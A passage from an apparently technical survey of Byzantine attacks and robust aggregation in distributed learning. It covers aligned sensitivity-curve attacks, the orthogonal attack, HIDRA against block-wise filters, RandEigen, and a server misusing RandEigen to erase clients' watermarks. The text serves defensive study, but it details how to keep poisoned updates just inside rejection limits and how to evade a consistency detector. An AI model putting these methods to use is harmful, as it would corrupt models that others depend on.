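They also show that Krum with mixing stays within 84 times this value. The trimmed mean attains the value exactly, which follows from the same argument about averages as before. With ten attackers among 100 workers, raising b from 10 to 20 increases the ratio from 0.125 to 0.29. Chen, Zhang and Huang therefore advise servers to overestimate the number of attackers as little as possible.

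On Gaussian data the advice would be the opposite, at least for b = 20. The extra trimming reduces the largest squared displacement from 0.045 to about 0.026 times the honest variance, but also reduces efficiency somewhat.

### Why defenders still test with attacks

Loose bounds make rules hard to compare. The published ranges for Krum and MultiKrum overlap, so they do not establish that MultiKrum has the smaller coefficient, although it usually does better in practice. The upper bound of 5.06 for the geometric median was about four times too high. When a defender compares rules by their upper bounds, the differences partly reflect how much work researchers put into the proofs.

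Even exact coefficients can predict training results badly. In the MNIST test with 17 workers, the trimmed mean has a smaller κ* than the geometric median (0.44 compared with 1.6), yet without mixing its lowest accuracy was 27%, compared with 58% for the geometric median. Allouah and colleagues had already observed that mixing greatly improves the trimmed mean in practice, even though its guarantee already had the best possible order without mixing. They suggest that average-case analysis might explain the improvement.

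Bounds that cover every attack can also lead a server to defend against attackers it does not face. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) considers attackers who can only change the labels on some workers' training data. When the workers' data differ enough, plain averaging has a learning error of the best possible order, and the robust rules do worse. However, averaging gives no protection if one of those workers sends an arbitrary vector.

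Tests that use attacks also have to account for differences between workers' data. *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity* adapts ALIE and inner product manipulation, two attacks designed for workers with similar data, to the larger variance that arises when workers' data differ. The adapted attacks often did more damage than newer ones built for that setting, so a defence that had passed the original versions could still fail.

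## Whether damage in one round adds up over training

A sensitivity curve describes one round, but training lasts hundreds or thousands. Attackers who shift the aggregator's output only slightly in each round may still ruin the model if their shifts add up. Whether the shifts add up depends on how consistently they point the same way and how strongly the honest gradients pull the model back.

### Push and pull

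Suppose the loss is shaped like a bowl with curvature h, the step size is η, and the attackers shift the model by b in the same direction every round. Let e(t) be the distance between the attacked model and the model that training would have produced without them. Each honest step removes a share ηh of this distance, so

e(t+1) = (1 − ηh) · e(t) + b.

The distance grows until the attackers' push balances the loss's pull in the other direction, at b/(ηh). With η = 0.05 and h = 1, this distance is 20b, or 20 times the damage of a single round. If the attackers choose a new random direction each round, most of the shifts cancel and the typical distance is 3.2b. On a flat loss, where nothing pulls the model back, 1,000 rounds produce a distance of 1,000b with a fixed direction and about 32b with random ones.

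A smaller step size does not reduce the accumulated damage if the honest updates differ only by their latest gradients. Halving η then halves the spread of the honest updates, and therefore b, but each shift takes twice as long to fade.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that some damage can remain however long training lasts. Their theorem covers every method that keeps no record of which worker sent which update, so it applies to the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and the geometric median. For any such method there is a training problem on which the expected loss stays above its minimum by an amount of order

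(f/n) · σ² / h,

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the honest gradients.

Suppose one update in ten contains an extra component of size M. Every honest worker could produce it by chance in a tenth of the rounds, or the same tenth of the workers could send it every round as an attack. A server that keeps no records receives the same updates in both cases, but the correct average differs by M/10. In the honest case the noise variance is about M²/10, so the squared error of M²/100 is a tenth of the variance, which matches the factor f/n in the formula.

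Karimireddy and colleagues describe the outcome as divergence, but the theorem proves a lasting error that grows without limit only as h approaches zero. This is compatible with the convergence bounds in the previous section, which also leave some error at the end. The theorem also requires a fairly large system, with at least 32 attackers for 1,000 rounds.

### Attacks that cancel themselves

Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, measured how often attacks reverse themselves from one round to the next. They trained a network on the MNIST digits, using a trimmed mean to aggregate the updates, with one fake client for every five genuine ones (about 17% of all clients). In each round they calculated the share of coordinates in which the malicious update had changed sign since the previous round.

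The attack of Fang and colleagues pushes against the direction of honest training. It reversed about 10% of the signs during nearly the first 1,000 rounds, when the model's error was high, and more than 40% in roughly the last 1,500 rounds, when the model recovered. MPAF, an attack that pulls the model towards a randomly chosen one, always reversed more than 35% of the signs.

The table shows the effect of such rates on one coordinate that moves one unit per round for 1,000 rounds, assuming that reversals are independent and nothing pulls the coordinate back.

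| Signs reversed per round | Typical distance after 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 |
| 10% | 95 |
| 40% | 39 |
| 50% (random) | 32 |

The measurements alone do not prove that reversals protected the model. Near the end of training, honest updates are mostly noise, so an attack that opposes them will reverse often whether or not it has been effective. Xie and colleagues tested this more directly in a second experiment. They drew a random sign for each coordinate before training and kept the signs fixed, adjusting only the size of the malicious updates. The table gives the error rates on MNIST.

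| Rule | No attack | Fang and colleagues | Shejwalkar and Houmansadr | Fixed signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 4.7% | 8.4% | 7.5% | 86.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 2.1% | 5.7% | 6.8% | 88.7% |
| MultiKrum | 2.1% | 6.0% | 6.8% | 75.3% |

The attackers in the two middle columns knew the aggregation rule and saw every honest update. Those with fixed signs had neither kind of information, but they did far more damage by pushing steadily in an arbitrary direction than the others did by optimizing each round separately. One exception was the Purchase dataset with a trimmed mean, where the attack of Fang and colleagues caused an error of 70%, compared with 54% for fixed signs.

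### Aligned sensitivity curve maximization

SCM has the same weakness, because a curve with several equal peaks gives the attacker no reason to choose the same one twice. In their 2024 preprint, Schroth and colleagues therefore extended it to aligned SCM. Write SC(t) for the sensitivity curve's vector in round t. The attacker chooses the malicious updates that maximize

‖SC(t)‖² + 2 · ‖SC(t−1)‖ · ‖SC(t)‖ · cos(SC(t−1), SC(t)),

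where the cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and −1 if they are opposite. Apart from a constant, this is the squared length of SC(t−1) + SC(t).

Suppose the previous vector had length 10 and pointed east. A new vector of length 10 scores 100 − 200 = −100 if it points west and 100 if it points north. A vector of length 8 pointing east scores 64 + 160 = 224, so the attacker accepts a lower point on the curve to get a better direction.

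The simplified form separates the two aims. The attacker maximizes ‖SC(t)‖² subject to

cos(SC(t−1), SC(t)) ≥ δ,

with δ close to 1. This condition looks back only one round. If δ is 0.95, the direction may turn by 18 degrees each time, so it could reverse completely in ten rounds. Schroth and colleagues avoid such drift in their simulations by pushing along a fixed vector of ones wherever the shape of the curve allows it.

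### What the two-round proof leaves out

The proof of aligned SCM considers the distance between the honest aggregate in one round and the attacked model in the next. This distance combines the two attacks' shifts, whose sum is a, with the honest change between them, b. Schroth and colleagues let the step size go to zero to remove a gradient step, although that step cancels out of their expression at any step size. They then use the inequality

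‖a + b‖² ≤ 2‖a‖² + 2‖b‖².

The attackers can no longer influence b, so the proof drops it and maximizes ‖a‖². This step removes the effect of the honest gradients from the problem.

Aligned SCM thus maximizes an upper bound on the distance, and a different attack may produce a larger true distance. Suppose the first attack moves a one-parameter model by +1, the honest workers then move it by −5, and the attackers can add either +3 or −2. Aligned SCM chooses +3, for a total of −1, while −2 would give a total of −6. But +3 is the more sensible attack, because −2 pushes the model further in the direction the honest workers are already moving it. Choosing −2 produces a larger distance only because the proof's measure of damage includes the honest workers' progress.

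Taking the step size to zero also removes much of the spread in honest weights that the attack relies on. If every worker is connected to every other and starts from the same model, the honest weights become identical, and a robust rule returns them unchanged. At a realistic step size, the honest spread and the honest pull are both roughly proportional to η, so neither is negligible compared with the other. The theorem is better understood as support for the rule of thumb that attackers should keep pushing in the same direction than as a calculation of the worst attack on a whole training run.

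### The training runs

In 2023, Schroth and colleagues simulated 32 agents jointly fitting a linear regression with ten parameters. They tested each robust rule against a large-value attack and three versions of SCM, designed for the trimmed mean, Talwar and the biweight. A rule usually did worst under the attack designed for it. Schroth and colleagues concluded that every rule they tested diverged.

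The attack designed for the biweight did slightly more harm to Talwar than to the biweight. The malicious values lie about 2.10 spreads from the centre. At that distance, the biweight's ψ function reduces their pull to 1.34, while Talwar's leaves it at 2.10 because it drops only values beyond 2.80. An attacker can therefore damage a rule without identifying it exactly.

The 2024 experiments used 30 agents, the same kind of regression and the MNIST digits. Without attackers, the aggregation rules reached accuracies of about 96% to 98% on MNIST. Under simplified aligned SCM, the model trained with the coordinate-wise Huber estimator did no better than random guessing. In both tasks, this attack harmed the Huber estimator and Iterative Outlier Scissor more than ALIE or a large-value attack did.

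These comparisons mainly test how far out the malicious values should lie. ALIE subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation in every coordinate, and the large-value attack sends a multiple of the vector of ones, so both already push in a consistent direction. A large-value attack on the median in the regression task tests alignment itself. Choosing a new random direction in every round did the least damage. Opposing the honest updates slowed training when there were few attackers and stopped it when there were more.

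The evidence covers small networks, one ten-parameter problem and one easy image task. The workers send plain gradient steps and do not use momentum, which is the standard defence against attacks of this kind. The tests do not include the attack of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr or the attack of Fang and colleagues.

The regression task also shows how a bounded shift can lead to unbounded error. Suppose the median combines updates from workers that all hold the same model, which is far from the solution by an equal amount in each of the ten coordinates. Each worker computes its gradient from one random sample. In any coordinate, about 60% of the honest steps then move towards the solution and 40% move away from it, however far off the model is. Attackers who always push away need only turn the 40% into a majority:

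f/n + 0.40 · (1 − f/n) > 0.5.

This happens once f/n exceeds about 0.17. Above that, the median moves the model farther away on average, and the balance point from the bowl-shaped example disappears because the pull never exceeds the push. If every worker averaged 32 samples, only about 7% of honest steps would go the wrong way, and the attackers would need about 46% of the workers to cause divergence. Whether training diverges in these simulations therefore depends heavily on how noisy the honest gradients are.

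### Self-centred clipping, the exception

In a network without a server, each worker can use its own model as a reference. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (2022) builds a rule on this idea, known as self-centred clipping. A worker with weights x₀ shortens every neighbour's deviation to a maximum length τ and averages the results:

output = x₀ + average of clip(xⱼ − x₀, τ),

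where clip leaves vectors shorter than τ unchanged and scales longer ones down to length τ. With a fixed τ, f attackers contribute at most fτ/n to the output. In 2023 Schroth and colleagues named this rule as a possible defence against SCM.

Malicious updates cause the largest displacement in one round when they lie opposite the honest neighbours' average deviation from x₀. But this deviation varies randomly between rounds, so the best attack for each round does not keep a consistent direction over time. It also does little more than keep a worker near its own model, an effect similar to lowering the learning rate. Schroth and colleagues conclude that no attack can satisfy both of their theorems exactly against this rule, and they leave the best compromise between height and alignment as an open problem.

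In the regression runs with an adaptive τ, the large-value attack did the most damage, probably because the attackers can raise the threshold themselves. Suppose τ is the root-mean-square distance from x₀ to all the received updates. If the attackers send updates at a very large distance D, then τ is about D√(f/n), and their contribution is about D · (f/n)^1.5. At a contamination rate of 10%, this is 0.032D, compared with 0.1D for plain averaging, but it still grows without limit as D increases.

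The original formula averages only over honest neighbours, which would prevent this. However, *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) objects that a worker would need to know which neighbours are honest to compute it. Raynal and Troncoso (2024), in *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning*, tested the version that uses all neighbours. Their attackers almost tripled the threshold by sending updates that drove the honest models apart.

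### The orthogonal attack

*Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) introduces relocated orthogonal perturbation, an attack on centred clipping, which is a related rule for systems with a server. The server clips each update around a reference r, the aggregate from the previous round. Earlier attacks such as ALIE place their malicious updates around the current honest average, so the server may clip much of the intended deviation. The new attack is called "relocated" because it places them around r instead.

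Let Δ be the direction of honest progress from r. The attacker starts with the vector of ones and removes its component along Δ, which leaves a vector p perpendicular to Δ. Every malicious worker sends

r + γ · p/‖p‖,

where γ sets the size of the perturbation. If γ is no larger than τ, the server does not clip it at all. The attackers need not break into the server to find r, because they can estimate it from the change in the broadcast model if they know the learning rate.

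A perturbation directly opposite Δ would only slow training, while a perpendicular one moves the model sideways. Unless Δ is close to the vector of ones, the perpendicular perturbation p also points in nearly the same direction every round, because removing the component along Δ changes the starting vector very little. The attack is therefore aligned even though it does not maximize the sensitivity curve.

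Özfatura and colleagues report that their attack reduced the accuracy of centred clipping and other robust rules by up to 33% in image classification. In Schroth and colleagues' regression runs, the attack was also effective against self-centred clipping, more so than the version that opposes Δ.

### Momentum and memory

Centred clipping was one half of a defence that Karimireddy and colleagues had proposed against attacks that build up over time. The other half is worker momentum. Instead of its latest gradient g(t), each worker sends a running average,

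m(t) = (1 − β) · g(t) + β · m(t−1).

If the noise is independent from round to round and the model moves slowly, averaging each worker's gradients with momentum β multiplies the noise variance by (1 − β)/(1 + β). The honest standard deviation falls to 23% of its original value with β = 0.9 and to 7% with β = 0.99. Attackers can displace a robust rule's output by an amount roughly proportional to the honest spread, so the possible displacement shrinks by roughly the same factor. The attackers' consistent push does not average out in the same way, which makes it easier to distinguish from honest noise.

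In the regression example, momentum with β = 0.9 has about the same effect as averaging 19 samples, so the contamination rate at which the median starts to move away from the solution rises from 17% to about 43%. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training with worker momentum converges under any aggregation rule that meets their definition of robustness. Without momentum, every rule they tested on the CIFAR-10 photographs, including centred clipping, lost considerable accuracy under ALIE.

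Momentum removes noise but not lasting differences between workers' data, which limits the defence in federated learning, where such differences are common.

The defence also assumes that the same workers stay Byzantine throughout. If attackers can take over different workers in each round, as Chen and colleagues allow, a record of individual workers no longer helps, and the lower bound of Karimireddy and colleagues applies to every method. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) illustrates the problem with three workers, one of them Byzantine at any time, over 3,000 rounds. When the Byzantine worker changed during training, training with momentum drifted towards poor solutions under both the average and the median. A worker that becomes honest again still sends a running average that contains its earlier malicious gradients.

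A server can also use its records to look for clients whose updates are suspiciously consistent. Xie and colleagues tested a detector that counts how many signs each client reverses between rounds. It easily found clients that never reversed any. To evade it, the attackers reversed a random selection of signs in every round and made those coordinates very small. At a reversal rate of about 8%, the detector no longer found them, but the attack still ruined the model. A consistent push can still add up over training because the random reversals cancel out.

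### Harm within the accepted distance

Raynal and Troncoso object to using distance as evidence of harm. A rule that accepts any update within a distance δ of some reference limits how far an attacker can move the model in one round, but not where the model ends up. To move it a total distance D, the attacker needs about D/δ rounds. A smaller δ slows both the attack and honest learning.

They also offer a theorem that a participant able to distinguish harmful from harmless updates perfectly would already know enough to train a good model alone. The theorem does not rule out useful bounds on the damage, because such bounds require much less than perfect discrimination. The estimate of D/δ rounds also ignores the pull of honest gradients, which can stop the model before it has moved as far as D.

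Their experiments show that the pull is often too weak. On MNIST, 2 of 20 participants tried to drive the model's weights to zero while the others used self-centred clipping. With a threshold of 5, honest participants learned quickly when nobody attacked, but the attackers gained almost complete control in just under 50 passes through the data. With a threshold of 0.5, the model moved very slowly towards the attackers' target, but honest participants learned nothing in that time even without an attack.

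Raynal and Troncoso also repeated a published diabetes study with 2 attackers among 10 participants. The resulting model predicted "no diabetes" for every patient. Because most patients in the test data did not have the disease, the error rate still settled at 32%, equal to the best result in the original study, and the defence appeared to have worked. In a driving task with one attacker among 11 vehicles, the steering error was more than twice that in the original work, although training for 300 passes instead of 3,000 may account for part of the difference. In the version of their paper published in 2025, they call such rules unsuitable for medical use and autonomous driving.

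Rangwala, Azzedin and colleagues (2025), in *Screen Before You Fetch*, tested the edge of the accepted region. Their 50 clients, 30% of them Byzantine, trained models to recognize handwritten letters and digits. Each client used BALANCE, a filter that accepts a neighbour's model only if it lies within a certain radius of the client's own. When the malicious models lay at 1.05 times the radius, the filter rejected them and the error rate was 29%. At 0.95 times the radius, the filter accepted them and the error rate rose to 90%.

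The filter thus behaves like a rule with a rejection point, but the region inside that point is very large. BALANCE initially sets the radius to γ times the length of the client's own model, with γ = 2 by default, and tightens it as training goes on. The permitted shift therefore depends on the size of the model, not the step size. Smaller gradient steps weaken the honest pull but not the attack, and the error bound that Rangwala and colleagues derive grows in proportion to 1/η. With malicious models still at 0.95 times the radius, reducing γ to 1 lowered the error rate to 57%, and reducing it to 0.5 lowered the rate to 34%.

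## What changes when updates have millions of dimensions

Even a small image classifier has hundreds of thousands of parameters, and each parameter is one coordinate of an update. Having so many coordinates makes the peak of the sensitivity curve harder for an attacker to find. It also increases the damage at the peak, because small shifts in many coordinates add up to a large overall shift.

### Searching for the peak

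The attacker can still search each coordinate separately against a coordinate-wise rule, but must also choose whether to push each coordinate up or down. If every coordinate has equal peaks above and below the centre, a million coordinates give 2 to the power 1,000,000 equally high points, which do very different amounts of harm. A random pattern of signs is almost perpendicular to the honest gradient, with a cosine typically 0.001 in magnitude, so it neither opposes nor helps training. A pattern that opposes the gradient's sign in every coordinate has a cosine of about −0.8 if the gradient's coordinates are roughly normal.

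The attack by Schroth and colleagues pushes the model along the vector of ones in every round. In a million dimensions, that vector is nearly perpendicular to most gradients, so the attack pushes the model sideways relative to the direction of descent.

Krum, MultiKrum and the geometric median treat all directions alike, so rotating all the updates rotates the output in the same way. Ninety honest updates differ in at most 89 independent directions, so the height of the curve at z depends on only 90 numbers rather than millions. Eighty-nine of them locate z within the space that the honest updates span, and the last is its distance from that space. A grid search over 90 numbers is still infeasible, but all directions perpendicular to that space are equivalent, so an attacker can pick one and search over distance alone.

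Schroth and colleagues plot the curves of these rules in two dimensions, where the peak can be in a very different place than it is in millions of dimensions. When Gaussian updates have two coordinates, each with standard deviation σ, 39% of them lie within σ of the centre. With a million coordinates, almost all of them are between 998σ and 1,002σ away. This leaves an empty space around the centre, which lets Krum accept distant outliers, and the two-dimensional plots don't show it.

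SCM's formulas for M-estimators are also hard to apply to rules that treat the vector as a whole. A multivariate M-estimator needs a d × d matrix that describes the spread of the updates, and with a million coordinates this matrix would have a trillion entries. To compute their attack, Schroth and colleagues replace it with a diagonal matrix that holds only the spread of each coordinate. Their regression task had just ten dimensions, yet even without attackers, the multivariate biweight and Talwar estimators took much longer to converge than the other rules. The researchers suspect this happened because each worker received too few updates for the number of dimensions.

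Identical outliers can make a rule look safer than it is. Suppose a server finds the direction in which 100 updates vary most, drops the ten updates farthest from the average along that direction, and averages the other 90. If ten attackers send the same very distant vector, they determine the direction, so the server drops all ten. The sensitivity curve for identical outliers therefore falls back to about zero.

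If five attackers send a vector 10,000σ from the honest average and the other five send one 100σ away in a perpendicular direction, the server drops the first five along with five honest updates. It keeps the second five, which move the average by about 5.6σ. The attackers can increase this shift without limit by moving both groups outwards, the first much faster than the second. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar objection to a defence by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr that considers only the dominant direction.

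### A million small shifts

Take n = 100, f = 10 and d = 1,000,000. Let every coordinate of the honest updates vary independently around the true gradient, following a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The formulas from the sections on each rule's worst outliers then give these displacements:

| Rule | Displacement from the honest average |
|---|---|
| Geometric median | 112σ |
| MultiKrum, m = 90 | 123σ |
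| Median | 140σ |
| Trimmed mean, b = 10 | 213σ |
| Krum | about 1,100σ |
| For comparison: sampling noise of the honest average | 105σ |

The last row shows the typical distance between the average of 90 honest updates and the true gradient, σ√(d/90). This error is present even when nobody attacks.

In any one coordinate, the median moves by only 0.14σ, but a million equal shifts produce a distance 1,000 times as large.

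In a single round, attackers shift the geometric median by about the size of the sampling noise. Over 100 rounds, the noise adds up to about 1,050σ because its direction is random, but attackers who push in the same direction every round can shift the model by 11,200σ if nothing pulls it back.

Attackers can aim the geometric median's whole displacement of 112σ against the gradient. With the coordinate-wise median, they can choose only the sign of the displacement in each coordinate. If the gradient's coordinates are normally distributed, only about 80% of the 140σ displacement opposes the gradient, which is also 112σ. Under either rule, attackers can reverse the average step once the true gradient is shorter than 112σ.

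The table leaves out the aggregation rules' own random error. Even without attackers, the median of 90 honest updates lies about 80σ from their average, and Krum's output lies about 990σ from it. Including this error raises the median's typical distance under attack to about 160σ.

The biggest simplification is the assumption that honest updates vary equally in every direction. If they varied in only 10,000 directions, with the same σ in each, the geometric median would move by 11σ instead of 112σ, so the number of parameters alone doesn't determine the damage.

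### Total variance and largest variance

The covariance matrix records how the updates vary in every direction. It is a d × d table whose entry in row j and column k measures how coordinates j and k vary together. The sum of its diagonal entries, called the trace, is the honest variance V that appears in the definition of κ. The spectral norm is the largest variance in any single direction. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) gives the formula

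λ = the largest average of ⟨v, xᵢ − x̄⟩² over all vectors v of length 1,

where x̄ is the honest average and ⟨v, xᵢ − x̄⟩ is the distance of update i from it along v.

In the example with a million coordinates, V is about 1,000,000σ², while the distribution's variance in any one direction is σ². The guaranteed limit on the squared displacement, κV, therefore grows with d even if κ does not. With 10 attackers among 100 workers, even the smallest possible κ*, 0.125, permits a displacement of

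√(0.125 · 1,000,000) · σ = 354σ.

Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026) point out in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* that the usual definition hides this dependence on dimension, even though some rules have an error that does not depend on d.

Those rules have error bounds proportional to √λ instead of √V. In the example, this could make the bound 1,000 times smaller, but only with enough workers. Since 90 updates differ in at most 89 independent directions, at least one direction has V/89 or more of their variance. The largest variance in the honest sample is therefore about 11,300σ² rather than σ², and its square root is 106σ. Published bounds often use the λ of the honest sample, so they can also grow with √d when there are far fewer workers than coordinates.

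### Filtering along the direction of greatest variance

Attackers who want to move the average a long way must also increase the variance. Suppose that a share ε of the updates lies at distance z from the honest average in some direction, and that the honest variance in that direction is s². The average then moves by εz, and the variance of all the updates in that direction is

(1 − ε)s² + ε(1 − ε)z².

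If the server keeps the variance in every direction below a limit ξ, the attackers can move the average by at most

εz ≤ √(ε/(1 − ε)) · √ξ.

For small ε, this is of order √ε, and d does not appear in it. At a contamination rate of 10%, it equals √ξ/3.

A filtering rule enforces such a limit. Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, describe the procedure that several of these rules share:

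1. The server finds the direction in which the updates vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is below ξ, the server returns the average.
3. Otherwise it reduces the weight of updates that lie far from the average along that direction, and starts again.

In the basic version, the update farthest out loses all its weight, and the others lose weight in proportion to their squared distance. The server makes at most 2εn passes. It finds a new direction in each pass, so it can also catch attackers who split into groups, as in the example of 10,000σ and 100σ.

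The limit ξ is usually between √20 (about 4.5) and 9 times λ. A much lower limit would remove many honest updates, while a higher one lets attackers send more extreme updates without having them removed. The server therefore needs a good estimate of the honest variance before it has identified the honest workers. It might take this estimate from a small set of clean data.

Tukey's generalization of the median to many dimensions achieved an error of order √ε before filtering did, but the best known algorithms for it take time that grows exponentially with d. Another alternative, based on sums of squares, was too slow for Choudhary and colleagues to run in more than about ten dimensions.

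### HIDRA

Filtering is also slow if the server works with the full covariance matrix. Choudhary and colleagues estimate that finding the direction of greatest variance takes about 150 seconds on one processor core for 10,000 coordinates. The time grows with the cube of the number of coordinates, so a million coordinates would take almost five years. Existing implementations therefore cut each update into blocks of 1,000 coordinates, filter each block separately and join the results.

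Choudhary and colleagues designed an attack on this shortcut and named it HIDRA. In each block, all the malicious workers send the same values. They start from the honest average and move back towards zero by a distance

z = √((ξ − λ) / (ε² + ε(1 − ε)²)),

where λ is the largest honest variance in the block. This distance keeps the total variance just below the limit, so the filter returns the plain average with every malicious update at full weight. The choice of direction shrinks the aggregate towards zero and slows learning. As with SCM against Talwar, the most damaging position is just inside the point of rejection.

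With ε = 0.2 and ξ = √20 · λ, the malicious values lie about 4.5 honest standard deviations out and move the block's average by 0.91 standard deviations. An error of that size in one block is consistent with the filter's guarantee. But a network with 320,000 parameters has 320 blocks, and equal errors in all of them combine to √320 times the error in one, or about 16 standard deviations. In general, the total error is of order √(εd), the same as for the median or the trimmed mean.

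A filter that examined whole updates would be more likely to detect the attack. The malicious deviations in the 320 blocks together form one long vector, and along that vector they add 320 times as much variance as they do in a single block.

Choudhary and colleagues tested HIDRA with 100 clients, including 20 malicious ones that had access to every honest update. The clients trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. With the standard filter, accuracy fell from 94% to 7% on MNIST, by 70 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST and by 62 on CIFAR-10. No-Regret, a related filter that adjusts the weights more gradually, did no better on the first two tasks. In several cases accuracy dropped from above 80% to below 10%, while earlier attacks lowered it by less than 5 points in the same set-up.

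Smaller groups of attackers had mixed success. When attackers controlled 5% of the clients, HIDRA still reduced accuracy on Fashion-MNIST by 74 points. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, accuracy fell most sharply when the attackers' share rose from 10% to 20%.

The server in these tests applied one fixed limit to all blocks, based on the largest honest variance expected in any of them. In blocks where honest updates varied less, attackers could therefore move much farther relative to the honest spread than the calculation above suggests. A separate limit for each block would remove this extra room, but the errors would still add up across blocks.

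### What a hundred workers can gain

Choudhary and colleagues argue that filtering is inherently slow. They construct a class of inputs for which a fast filter would also give a fast way to find the direction of greatest variance, and they know of no method that finds it quickly in general.

But with only 100 workers, the direction is easy to find. It must be a combination of the 100 updates' deviations from their average, so the server can compute it from a 100 × 100 table of inner products between those deviations. For a million coordinates, filling in this table takes about five billion multiplications. An ordinary computer can do that in seconds, so the server in the HIDRA experiments could have filtered whole updates.

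Filtering whole updates might not have helped much. The table below shows the earlier Gaussian example with a million coordinates and 10% attackers, assuming that the server sets ξ to √20 times the largest variance in the honest sample and that the attackers send identical updates just inside this limit.

| Rule | Displacement with 100 workers | With far more workers than coordinates |
|---|---|---|
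| Filter on whole updates | 75σ | 0.6σ |
| Filter on 1,000 blocks | 96σ | 20σ |
| Geometric median | 112σ | 112σ |

With enough workers, filtering whole updates is nearly 200 times better than the geometric median, and cutting the updates into blocks loses most of that advantage. With only 100 workers, neither filter does much better than the geometric median, because the honest workers' updates vary widely in some directions and the variance limit has to be high enough to allow for that. HIDRA exploits the blocks, but much of the √d in this example comes from having too few workers.

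### RandEigen

In 2025, Lee and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on HIDRA, proposed a faster filter called RandEigen. It differs from the standard filter in two ways.

The server first multiplies each update by a random matrix that reduces the number of coordinates while roughly preserving distances between updates. With the chosen settings, a million coordinates become about 1,400. The server then looks for outliers among the shorter vectors and removes the corresponding full updates. The method's running time is proportional to n · d, apart from logarithmic factors.

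Second, the server doesn't need an estimate of the variance of honest updates. It removes updates at random, with higher probability the farther they lie along the direction of greatest variance. It stops when the largest variance barely changes, after 2εn passes, or when fewer than (1 − 5ε)n updates remain. An attacker can no longer place its updates just below a known limit.

Lee and colleagues found that RandEigen ran 15 times as fast as the standard filter with 1,000 coordinates and more than 300 times as fast with about 9,000. In training runs, where the older filters worked in blocks, RandEigen took two to three seconds per round and the older filters took 32 to 42.

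The next table gives accuracy under HIDRA with 20% malicious clients. The first two tasks used 100 clients and small image networks. In the third, 20 clients fine-tuned BERT, a language model with more than 100 million parameters, to classify sentiment as positive or negative.

| Task | Standard filter | No-Regret | RandEigen | RandEigen without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 9.8% | 10.0% | 93.4% | 94.5% |
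| Fashion-MNIST | 10.1% | 10.5% | 76.8% | 81.1% |
| Sentiment | 43.7% | 47.1% | 92.7% | 92.5% |

RandEigen did about as well as the other two filters against older attacks, including ones that plant hidden errors in the model. It kept working up to a contamination rate of about 33%. Without attackers, it lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points compared with plain averaging.

The proved guarantee is much weaker than these results. For ε up to 1/12, Lee and colleagues bound the expected displacement by

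√20 · (2/ε + 2) · √λ.

The bound is called near-optimal because the factor multiplying √λ does not depend on the dimension d. But that factor grows from 116 when the fraction of attackers ε is 1/12 to about 900 when ε is 0.01, so the bound gets worse as attackers become rarer, whereas an error of order √ε would shrink.

At ε = 1/12, the trimmed mean guarantees a displacement of at most 0.32√V. RandEigen's bound is smaller only if V is more than about 135,000 times λ, which would require more than 135,000 workers. The proof also gives only a weak guarantee for the random projection. For a million coordinates, it allows up to a 36% chance that an update's removal probability is off by more than 0.11.

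The tests also don't show what an attacker who knew about RandEigen could do. Lee and colleagues used the version of HIDRA designed for filters with a fixed limit, and they attribute its failure partly to how closely it fits that limit. A new version could place the malicious updates closer to the honest ones.

In the Gaussian example with 100 workers, ten identical updates 336σ from the honest average add only as much variance in their own direction as the honest updates already have in other directions, so the direction of greatest variance would no longer identify them. If the server kept them all, they would move the average by 34σ, a third of the sampling noise. If their direction stayed the same in every round, the accumulated shift would exceed the accumulated noise after about ten rounds. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks may succeed without moving any single update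 much, and leave these to future work.

Filtering can also remove honest workers whose data are unusual. Huang, Shao and Baluta (2025) used RandEigen to do this deliberately in *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning*. In their experiments, 30 clients fine-tuned language models with up to 410 million parameters. Some clients trained on text with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that would later let them prove that the model had learned from their data. All the clients followed the protocol, but the server used RandEigen to try to suppress this evidence.

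When two of the 30 clients used watermarked text, RandEigen removed their updates about 96% of the time, and tests on the finished model no longer detected the watermark. About half of the updates it removed came from clients without watermarks. The model's loss rose by at most 0.34%, which made the removal of honest updates hard to notice.

Huang and colleagues filtered each layer of the network separately. Even with RandEigen, they had to split the largest layers into 8 or 16 parts to fit in their graphics processor's 80 gigabytes of memory. These parts are far larger than the old blocks of 1,000 coordinates, but attackers could again add as much error to each one as the filter allows. With 100 parts of similar variance, the combined error could be ten times the error in a single part.

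## What an attacker can do without seeing the honest updates

The sensitivity curve depends on the honest updates of the current round, so an attacker who cannot see them cannot compute it exactly. Both SCM papers calculate their attacks from honest data. In 2023 Schroth and colleagues suggested that an attacker could instead use the malicious workers' own updates to estimate the best outlier, but they did not test this.

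In a network without a server, attackers see many honest updates anyway, because honest workers send them to all their neighbours, including malicious ones. Schroth and colleagues simulated networks where any two workers had a 70% chance of being neighbours. In these networks, one malicious neighbour receives about 70% of the other honest updates that reach its target, and two that share what they receive have about 91%. The attackers only have to wait for these updates before sending their own.

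In federated learning, workers send updates only to the server, so an attacker who controls f workers doesn't see the honest updates. The attacker does know the current model and the data of those f workers, and can compute the update each would have sent if it were honest. This gives the attacker at least f honest samples. It may give more, because one worker's data can fill many batches. When 30 workers share the 60,000 MNIST training images equally, each holds 2,000, enough for 62 separate batches of 32. An attacker with a single worker can compute a gradient from each batch and learn how much honest gradients vary. Below, m is the number of independent honest updates that the attacker can compute.

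### What each rule requires

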